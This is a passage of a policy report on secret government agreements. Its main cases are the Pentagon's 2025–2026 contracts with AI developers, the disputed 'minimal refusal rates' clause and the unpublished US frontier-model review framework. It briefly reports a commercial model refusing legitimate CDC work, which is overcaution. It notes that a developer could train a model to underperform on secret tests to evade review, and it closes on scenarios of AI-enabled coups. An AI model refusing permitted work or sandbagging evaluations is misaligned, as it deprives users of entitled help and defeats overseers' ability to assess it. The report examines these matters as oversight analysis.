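Congress tightened the law in December 2022, partly in response to this research. From September 2023 the department had to report each month on agreements that had been concluded and those that had taken effect, and explain the legal authority for each. It had to publish most agreements within 120 days. Congress also extended the rules to nonbinding agreements that could significantly affect foreign policy, because officials had been able to avoid the Case Act by making a commitment nonbinding.

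GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), the first review of the reform by Congress's audit agency, found that 90 of 311 agreements reached Congress late. One agreement concluded in early November 2024 did not arrive until the end of March 2025. The State Department missed the publication deadline about half the time, and its website spread the texts and legal explanations over four pages, with no way to search them together. The department rejected a recommendation that it periodically ask other agencies to confirm that they had submitted everything.

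*GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (Hollis, 2026) says compliance worsened after the period GAO studied. Hollis, who once worked in the State Department's treaty office, sees a problem of incentives, because officials build careers on negotiating agreements and gain nothing from reporting them. In 1988–1989 and 2005–2007, Congress withheld money for carrying out agreements that were reported late, but the restriction on each agreement ended as soon as Congress received the text. The Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* proposes an automatic restriction that would last until Congress voted to lift it. It also favours waiting periods before agreements take effect, which US law already requires for international fishery agreements.

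The reform's largest gap is its exemption for nonbinding agreements made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, the bodies most likely to have side agreements. The Cato Institute reports that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements in response to a FOIA lawsuit. Congress received reports of 88 nonbinding agreements in the 18 months GAO studied. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway assembled more than 3,000 nonbinding agreements for what they describe as the first empirical study of the American ones. Many nonbinding agreements are probably routine, but an overseer cannot tell which without the texts.

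Outsiders can sue to enforce the duty to publish agreements. In March 2026 the Lawfare Institute, which publishes the website Lawfare, sued the State Department for failing to post agreements, including deals on accepting deported migrants and on Ukrainian minerals. In a ruling on 31 August, reproduced in LAW.co's *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (2026), a federal judge let the claims about specific agreements proceed but dismissed a broader challenge to the department's general practice. Lawfare had learned of these agreements from news reports. Such a lawsuit can force the government to release the text of an agreement that outsiders already know about, but not one whose existence is still hidden from them.

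### Protection for people who speak out

Whistleblower laws aim to raise the chance that an insider will talk. Two of the three secrets in Grimes's sample show why protecting internal complaints may not be enough. Frederic Whitehurst's superiors at the FBI ignored hundreds of letters he wrote to them about its forensic work between 1992 and 1997. Peter Buxtun raised concerns inside the Public Health Service about the Tuskegee study and went to the press after managers failed to take them seriously.

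The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 generally protects US federal employees who report wrongdoing, but it excludes the intelligence agencies. Their staff can take urgent concerns to an inspector general and, through a set procedure, to the congressional intelligence committees. Neither the Act nor these channels protect someone who gives classified information to a journalist.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, gives staff at AI companies specific protection. It bars frontier AI developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an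 anonymous internal channel and tell the person who used it what they have done about the report.

These provisions are poorly suited to exposing side agreements. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, but lawyers, sales staff or executives would be more likely to handle a private understanding with a government department. Older California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected violations of law to the authorities. But an official's promise not to apply a rule may break no law, in which case an employee who knows about it has no violation to report.

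Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. As introduced, it covered contractors as well as employees. It protected reports to regulators and Congress about violations of federal law involving AI, and reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It also barred companies from making workers sign these rights away. A lawyer or contractor who knew of an undisclosed exemption could have reported it under the bill's protection if the exemption broke federal law or left such a danger unaddressed.

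## Contract records: the Pentagon and AI developers, 2025 to 2026

Most of what the public knows about the Pentagon's agreements with frontier AI developers comes from lawsuits, excerpts OpenAI chose to publish, and a leak about Google. The existence of the agreements was never secret, but their terms were, and the terms of the 2026 agreements covering classified military networks are still largely secret.

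### The agreements of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (CDAO, 2025). Actual payments can be far smaller. Poulson reported in spring 2026, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, that the Pentagon had committed only $2 million under OpenAI's agreement.

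The news outlet The Intercept requested the contracts under FOIA and then sued for them with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Its September 2026 article, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, described more than 400 pages that the government had released, many of them heavily redacted. The pages cover the original agreements and some later amendments.

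The companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four agreements also allow the Pentagon to give the companies test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. Under the same agreements, the companies give feedback on those plans, describe what their current models can do and predict what future ones will do. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.

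Each company must also forecast the risks of coming models so that the Pentagon is not taken by surprise. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest, because the companies would be judging the dangers of their own products. The companies know things about unreleased models that nobody else could tell the Pentagon. But a supplier that advises its customer on strategy can also steer it towards buying more, so a congressional committee reviewing the purchases would want to know about that role.

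### The clause on "minimal refusal rates"

Developers train their models to decline some requests, usually for safety reasons. One released document, amendment P00003, lists among OpenAI's deliverables "Mission Models" for national security work that have "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that both sides signed a separate form on 6 February 2026 in which OpenAI accepted an amendment with that number.

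OpenAI replied that it had never agreed to such wording. It said the document was an early Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon had removed the phrase when OpenAI objected. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date.

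OpenAI's denial is broader than the Pentagon's. It covers every contract OpenAI has signed, while a Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if a later amendment had replaced a contract that contained it. The amendment of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text under it. The document proves what the Pentagon wanted, but the government has not released the version signed on 6 February, which would show what OpenAI accepted.

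Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. It could also have a milder meaning, because ordinary commercial models sometimes refuse legitimate government work. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the company had to help fix the problem.

### Anthropic's break with the Pentagon

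That episode is known from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, which revealed far more about the negotiations than the FOIA release did. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) draws on sworn statements and on emails between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon.

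US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. A usage policy written for the Pentagon allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to enforce the policy.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that existing law had not been written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control.

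Michael stated that during these talks, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If the two sides had adopted this proposal, anyone reading the contract would have seen the prohibitions but not when Anthropic had waived them.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant treating it as essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies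 to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California court suspended the measures in March, and on 27 August it ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. It also held that the law in question covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", which did not describe Anthropic.

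The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concerned a law with broader wording. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's public statements. The California court had concluded the opposite. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now apply the designation to any contractor that enforced terms the government disliked.

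As a result, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, while other federal agencies can still use it (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to the rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

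### The excerpts OpenAI published

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The next day it published several paragraphs of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), using the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The company said the agreement ruled out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

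The quoted clauses are less absolute. They allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". They forbid it to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the prohibition depends partly on policy the Pentagon writes. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The excerpts give the date of one directive on autonomous weapons. They also name several other authorities, such as the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but no quoted sentence provides that the current versions will still apply if those authorities are changed.

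After criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording on 2 March that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and extends the ban on deliberate tracking to personal data bought from commercial sellers. A former Pentagon official quoted in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* called the word "intentionally" a "get out of jail free card". Intelligence agencies have long said that they may lawfully collect Americans' data while watching foreigners, and they do not consider this targeting Americans. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers on citizens as "surveillance" at all. Both The Intercept and Carson have connections to the dispute. The outlet is suing OpenAI over copyright, and Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

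OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. OpenAI quoted no clause saying so. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said that a real restriction would be in the contract, and that only publishing the contract could clear up the confusion. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, told a critic that she was not obliged to share the contract's wording.

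Poulson found that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command when it made the statement about the NSA. The same officer has led both Cyber Command and the NSA, and Paul Nakasone, who formerly held both posts, now sits on OpenAI's board. But Cyber Command is a military command separate from the NSA and was paying for training on AI platforms, so the contract does not contradict OpenAI's statement.

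### Google's classified contract

In April 2026 The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement allowing the Pentagon to use its models for "any lawful government purpose". Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* summarises the report, which relied on an anonymous source at Google. The two sides reportedly agreed that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the contract reportedly gives Google no right to control or veto what the government does.

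If the report is accurate, Google cannot use the contract to enforce its stated principle. A company spokesperson told Reuters that providing access on standard industry terms was a responsible way to support national security, and repeated Google's view on surveillance and weapons. Nearly 600 employees had signed an open letter urging Google's chief executive to refuse classified military work.

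### What each source reveals

| Source | What it reveals | What it leaves out | Who chose what to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Intercept's FOIA suit | Terms of the 2025 agreements and some of OpenAI's 2026 amendments | New deliverables, the oversight section and the other companies' classified agreements | The Pentagon |
| Anthropic's lawsuit | Usage limits, emails and the government's stated reasons | Most terms unrelated to the dispute | Both sides, through what they filed |
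| OpenAI's excerpts | Exact wording of some limits on use | The rest of the contract | OpenAI |
| The leak about Google | The permitted purposes and the lack of a veto | The full text and any exceptions | The anonymous source |

OpenAI's agreement of 27 February is the only one that can be checked through two of these sources. In its post, OpenAI presented the engineers it would send to the Pentagon mainly as an added safeguard. Under the released amendment, they will help government staff set up and use the system, and the Pentagon can send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The engineers could do both jobs, but someone who read only the post would have thought of them as monitors.

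The same amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents on Google and xAI. The government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so the missing section does not show that they accepted less oversight.

A FOIA suit is the best of these sources for wording because it produces the government's own documents, but the dispute over P00003 shows that even an official release can be unreliable about which version the parties signed. A company can publish accurate excerpts quickly while leaving out whatever qualifies them. The leak revealed a classified agreement that neither FOIA nor Google had made public, though readers have to trust a person they cannot identify.

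### Prototype agreements and public records

The Pentagon made these awards through "other transaction agreements", a type of contract that Congress has authorised for purposes such as building prototypes. They fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary government purchases, which makes them harder to track.

First, they leave fewer public traces. Poulson explains that they do not have to appear on USASpending.gov, the main public website on federal spending. A second procurement database listed many of them, but in February 2026 the government began redirecting its visitors to a site that requires an account. Poulson thinks these rules partly explain why almost nobody noticed OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command.

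Second, outsiders can infer less about the terms of a prototype agreement. An ordinary contract includes many standard clauses from the published regulation, so outsiders can know much of what it requires without seeing it. The parties to a prototype agreement negotiate more of the terms themselves. Even a complete spending database would list the supplier and the amount but not the conditions of use.

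Congress openly created this exemption from the ordinary rules, so the Pentagon's use of it is not in itself a side agreement. But the exemption makes it easier for officials to hide one.

### The government's case for secrecy and against a veto

The government justified its redactions by citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Both reasons have some merit. An adversary could infer which operations the Pentagon plans to automate from a list of what it is buying, and a company's rivals could learn from its prices or technical methods. These reasons less clearly justify redacting an entire oversight section. Details of monitoring might help someone evade it, but naming who reviews the system's use probably would not. Neither reason would prevent the Pentagon from showing the full text to a congressional committee in private.

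The government's case against a contractor's veto is about who should make military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. According to its statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. This is close to the ordinary principle of civilian control, and an unelected company is a poor substitute for a legislature. But the principle also requires officials to answer for the terms they accept, which is difficult when the public cannot read those terms.

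At a hearing in May, a government lawyer said the military feared that Claude might contain restrictions it did not know about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each model first. These findings address the fear that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, but they are less reassuring about restrictions built in during training, because tests cannot cover every situation.

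OpenAI's agreement is hard to reconcile with this argument. OpenAI says that it runs its own safety system in the cloud, keeps full discretion over it and can update the software that checks for forbidden uses. If so, it can block a military request more directly than Anthropic could. Perhaps the Pentagon objected less to technical control than to written limits that went beyond the law, or perhaps OpenAI has overstated its control. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that companies will build fewer safeguards if any safeguard can lead to a designation.

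### Do the terms exempt anyone from a legal check?

A side agreement must suspend a public rule, and none of the known terms does. "All lawful uses" removes only restrictions that a company had added and leaves every law in force. Hegseth also made the clause a general requirement in a public memorandum, so it is a policy rather than a side agreement. If OpenAI did agree to "minimal refusal rates", it changed how a product behaves without changing what the law allows.

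The clause matters where the law is permissive or unclear. According to The Intercept, the Pentagon's lawyers have approved buying Americans' phone location data without a warrant, so surveillance that many people would expect to be illegal may count as a lawful use. In such cases, Anthropic's limits would have been stricter than the law. Dropping them removes a private check, but the courts and Congress keep their powers.

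It is also unclear who would benefit from an exemption. In the army cases, an official released a subordinate body from control, whereas here the Pentagon is the company's customer. A hidden term could favour the company, for instance by waiving a duty to report failures or submit to audits. It could also favour the Pentagon, if the two sides agreed to keep no record of certain uses. The redacted oversight section is an obvious place to look for such terms, but its heading does not show whether the rules in it are strict or lax.

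The public has seen only part of the text, and The Intercept's reporting does not show whether any congressional committee has seen the rest. The government has also not published its framework for reviewing new frontier models. On present evidence, the Pentagon and the companies have set conditions of use in private. Showing that they made a side agreement would require finding a term that releases one of them from a public rule, and proof that they kept the term from the people who enforce that rule.

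## An unpublished framework: US review of frontier AI models in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration wrote a framework for reviewing frontier AI models before their release. It showed the framework to several of the companies whose models it would review, but refused to publish it. The framework could affect who gets to use a new model, unlike the Pentagon contracts, which are secret terms between a customer and its suppliers.

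### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

One was a set of classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Developers and researchers see the assessments only "as appropriate".

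The other was a voluntary framework, designed with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom they choose together. The government's early access could be much shorter than 30 days, and it ends when these partners get the model, which may be before the public does.

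The order does not authorise mandatory licences or permits for new models. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were narrow, or the reviews were too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model.

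Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to voluntary testing that gave NIST, the federal standards institute, access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would also hand over models before release. A week later, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the details had disappeared from the department's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why.

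### The framework and the companies that saw it

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to The Next Web. The official would not describe its contents and told reporters that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework.

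Some companies already knew much more than the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft and sent the White House joint comments, according to Politico's reporting as summarised in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked to continue A/B testing (comparing versions of a product) during development without government interference, and the White House reportedly agreed.

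Officials briefed companies on the framework on 4 August. Fortune (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them, while Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks* listed Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta. The government has not said which companies agreed to take part, and attending the briefing does not mean that a company did.

### Protect Democracy's requests and lawsuit

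On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to two White House offices, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority behind the framework. It also asked about the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the administration had set up under the same order and announced in July.

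The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), one of the two White House offices, replied that it would need more than 20 days. On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four bodies. The group stressed in its *Complaint* (2026) that it was asking only for the unclassified procedures and terms, not the classified tests or threshold. It argued that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms and legal basis it has not seen, and that excluded companies cannot find out why they were excluded.

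By mid-September the other White House office, which handles science and technology policy, had released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had redacted nearly everything of interest. The pages still showed that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions.

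On 15 September the group narrowed its request to four categories of records. But the government then declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement the two sides had reached that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, ONCD wrote that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The letter came with an index describing each record, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises:

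| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a confidentiality law, privileged government discussions |
| Draft executive order of 24 May, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Privileged government discussions and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, a confidentiality law, confidential business information |

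None of the records was described as setting out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

The index shows that officials were already approving partners for early access on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so they began before the rules were finished. The government also said that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. This suggests that developers propose some of their own customers and officials clear them, though the index does not describe the procedure.

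The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because that FOIA exemption covers only properly classified information. The government may have classified the framework since then, or the document may contain some classified details, such as the threshold. But officials would normally black out such details and release the rest, and ONCD said it could not reasonably separate any part for release. The claim of privileged discussions is also questionable, because the document was finished and officials had gone through it with outside companies.

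A judge could test these claims, if necessary by reading the seven pages in private. Bot Mutiny found no ruling as of 6 November. It appears that by early December no court had ruled and the government had released nothing more.

### What the complaint alleges without direct knowledge

The complaint presents some facts as known and others "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but does not know firsthand. Readers can easily miss the difference, which matters most for the claim about OpenAI.

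| Alleged "on information and belief" | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| In late June OpenAI privately agreed with the government to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted | A CNBC headline of 26 June attributed the limit to a government request; no text is public |
| The government applies the framework to each new model release | The index shows approvals of partners until mid-September, but not that every release went through review |
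| GOLD EAGLE's information-sharing depends on liability protections in a 2015 cybersecurity law | At the launch, an official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without that law's renewal |
| Each agency holds relevant records | The October letter, written for all four, listed 30 records |

Protect Democracy had been less careful in August, when it presented the OpenAI agreement as fact, citing the CNBC report. A company can grant a government request without making an agreement that sets terms and promises something in return. Even if OpenAI did make such an agreement, the known part restricted the company, so it would count as an exemption only if officials had released OpenAI from some other rule in exchange.

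The complaint describes another event that month without such a qualification. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued a directive to Anthropic that led within 90 minutes to the worldwide suspension of access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department used an export-control power that, according to Protect Democracy, officials had never before used to control access to an AI model. It first let an undisclosed group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on 30 June.

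### The federal testing centre

The public might have learned about the government's reviews from the Commerce Department's testing centre, which used to publish reports on the safety of certain AI systems. In November, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described the centre as a small office that had stopped publishing and had no permanent leader. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

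Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials described a request, so it is unclear how regularly staff now report this way, or whether the White House has changed any findings. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

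Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress results to suit the AI companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since an office can gain influence within the government while the public learns less from it.

Moving staff closer to the White House does not exempt any company from a rule, and an administration can legitimately direct its own experts. The loss of public reports is more serious for oversight, because outsiders could compare them with a company's own safety claims. In August, members of Congress began asking why publication had stopped. Officials were also refusing to release the framework that month, though no public evidence shows that they planned this together with the halt in publication.

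### The accord of 29 September

Trump was more public about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence"). He signed it on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He posted the text on his social media site that evening. CNA reported on 3 December that members of his AI task force had met company representatives that day and announced dates for some of the steps.

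| Public commitment | Date announced on 3 December | Still undisclosed or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and behaviour, including hacking and biological and chemical threats | A process by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | The standards themselves |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 | How much of its work outsiders will see |
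| An independent external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Who chooses the auditor and by what standards |
| An independent committee of the company's board | The companies "will aim" for a meeting by 31 January 2027 | What happens if the committee finds a breach |

The accord's whole text is public, including the companies' promise to meet regularly to set standards and a statement that it may make sense to turn the steps into law (CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*). It contains no penalties or means of enforcement, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted. Trump called it "morally binding". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In November the Associated Press reported that the administration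 had not said how it would monitor the companies.

A voter who reads the accord knows what the companies promised and can complain if January passes without a board meeting. Voters cannot do this with the framework, which is also voluntary. But the companies may be able to meet the accord's deadlines with little effort, by hiring an auditor by December and giving it little access. The accord's published text does not promise that the public will see any audit.

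The companies may have signed in return for an unpublished assurance that the government would not regulate them. No evidence of such an assurance has appeared, and Trump's open preference for self-policing is enough to explain the accord.

### Why the government might keep the framework secret

Protect Democracy calls the framework and the related programmes a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The evidence for this mostly concerns pressure on developers to take part. The order rules out using its review provisions to create a licence, but it does not limit the Commerce Department's separate export-control powers, which the department had just used to take two Anthropic models offline. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year. A developer could reasonably worry about the consequences of refusing a voluntary review, and the Congressional Research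 Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance.

But a licensing system needs someone who can refuse a licence. No public record shows that the government has blocked a release under the framework or punished a company for staying out of it. OpenAI's restricted release in June comes closest, but it happened before the framework was finished. The evidence so far fits strong informal influence over early access better than a hidden licensing system.

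The framework may also favour established companies. Three large developers commented jointly on the draft and reportedly won at least one change, while smaller rivals could not read the draft. Choosing trusted partners from developers' customer lists could give the chosen customers an advantage over competitors, who may not know that anyone has early access. Protect Democracy also raised the suspicion that companies' donations to the president's political causes might influence how the government treats them, but it offered no evidence that donations had affected any decision on a model.

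Consulting the companies is normal, however, because they know how models are built and released. When agencies write ordinary regulations, they usually publish a draft so that rivals and critics can respond too. The review also burdens the large developers more than anyone else. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as covering models whose code is not public, so open models, which anyone can download, seem to fall outside it.

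The White House says parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This is a persuasive reason to withhold the tests themselves. A developer who knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid being covered, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities worry the NSA. A list of trusted partners would also show thieves where to look for an unreleased model. These reasons don't explain why the public cannot know the legal authority for the framework or how a company applies to become a partner.

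The framework may contain little. It is seven pages long, and the order had already announced its main elements. Officials might prefer not to publish a document that would disappoint people who expect strict testing, in which case the lawsuit has given the framework more importance than it deserves. But even a short document can contain an important exemption. The CIA's 1982 memorandum on reporting crimes, for example, exempted paid informants by changing one definition.

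The need to protect tests and customer lists probably explains much of the secrecy, and a wish to avoid criticism may explain the rest. Some evidence suggests that the framework gives some companies an unfair advantage, but it comes only from one reported concession and a short description of how officials chose partners.

### Could a system of review hide exemptions?

The arrangements with armies and intelligence agencies removed checks that the law provided for, whereas the framework adds one. No federal law had required developers to show the government their models before release, so a company that skips the voluntary review escapes no legal duty. On the known facts, the framework is not a side agreement, even though the government has hidden its text from the public and, according to Protect Democracy, from Congress.

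Unpublished rules can contain exceptions that mislead people who rely on the published order. The reported concession on A/B testing might be one, depending on its exact wording. It changes little if it covers only experiments inside a company. But if it lets a developer try an unreviewed model on ordinary users and call this development, those users could have the model before the review that the order seemed to promise.

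The confidentiality terms matter at least as much. According to Axios, the framework is supposed to set out what the government may do with a model and what it may not disclose. Developers need some protection, because testers may see trade secrets. But if the terms stopped testers from telling a regulator or a congressional committee about a serious danger that the law required them to report, that would be a side agreement. There is no evidence that the framework contains such a term.

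The simplest way to exempt a company would be for the NSA's director to decide that its model falls below the classified threshold. This would require no clause, and the company would then have no reason to submit the model for review. The decision might be correct, but outsiders could not tell a correct decision from a favour without knowing both the threshold and the model's results. Protect Democracy did not ask for the threshold or the tests, and its four narrowed categories do not include decisions that a model is not covered. It could therefore obtain every page it has sued for and still not learn whether the government had exempted a model in this way. A congressional committee with security clearance could find out by asking the NSA for a list of the models it had assessed and decided were not covered.

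## Hidden deals in AI scenarios, compared with the army cases

No public evidence shows that US officials have secretly released an AI developer from a legal duty, but several writers on AI have described what officials and developers might agree in private once AI becomes much more powerful. These accounts are projections, and some are openly fictional. Most concern either artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, or systems far beyond it.

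The most detailed account is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought of how a few people could use advanced AI to take over a country. In April 2025, the study said the danger depended on systems much more capable than any that existed then. Part of that gap has since closed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei pointed to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as proof that AI models now matter to national strategy.

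### What officials and developers might agree

A government could secretly exempt a developer from safety tests, or from liability for accidents, in return for exclusive use of its best models. None of these writers describes that exact exchange, but they explain what each side might want from it. Forethought expects developers to use their strongest models internally for months before release, and to keep the most dangerous abilities from the public for much longer. A head of state could demand access on national security grounds. If nobody else had a comparable system, they could use it to plan election campaigns, find loopholes in constitutional safeguards or break into opponents' computers.

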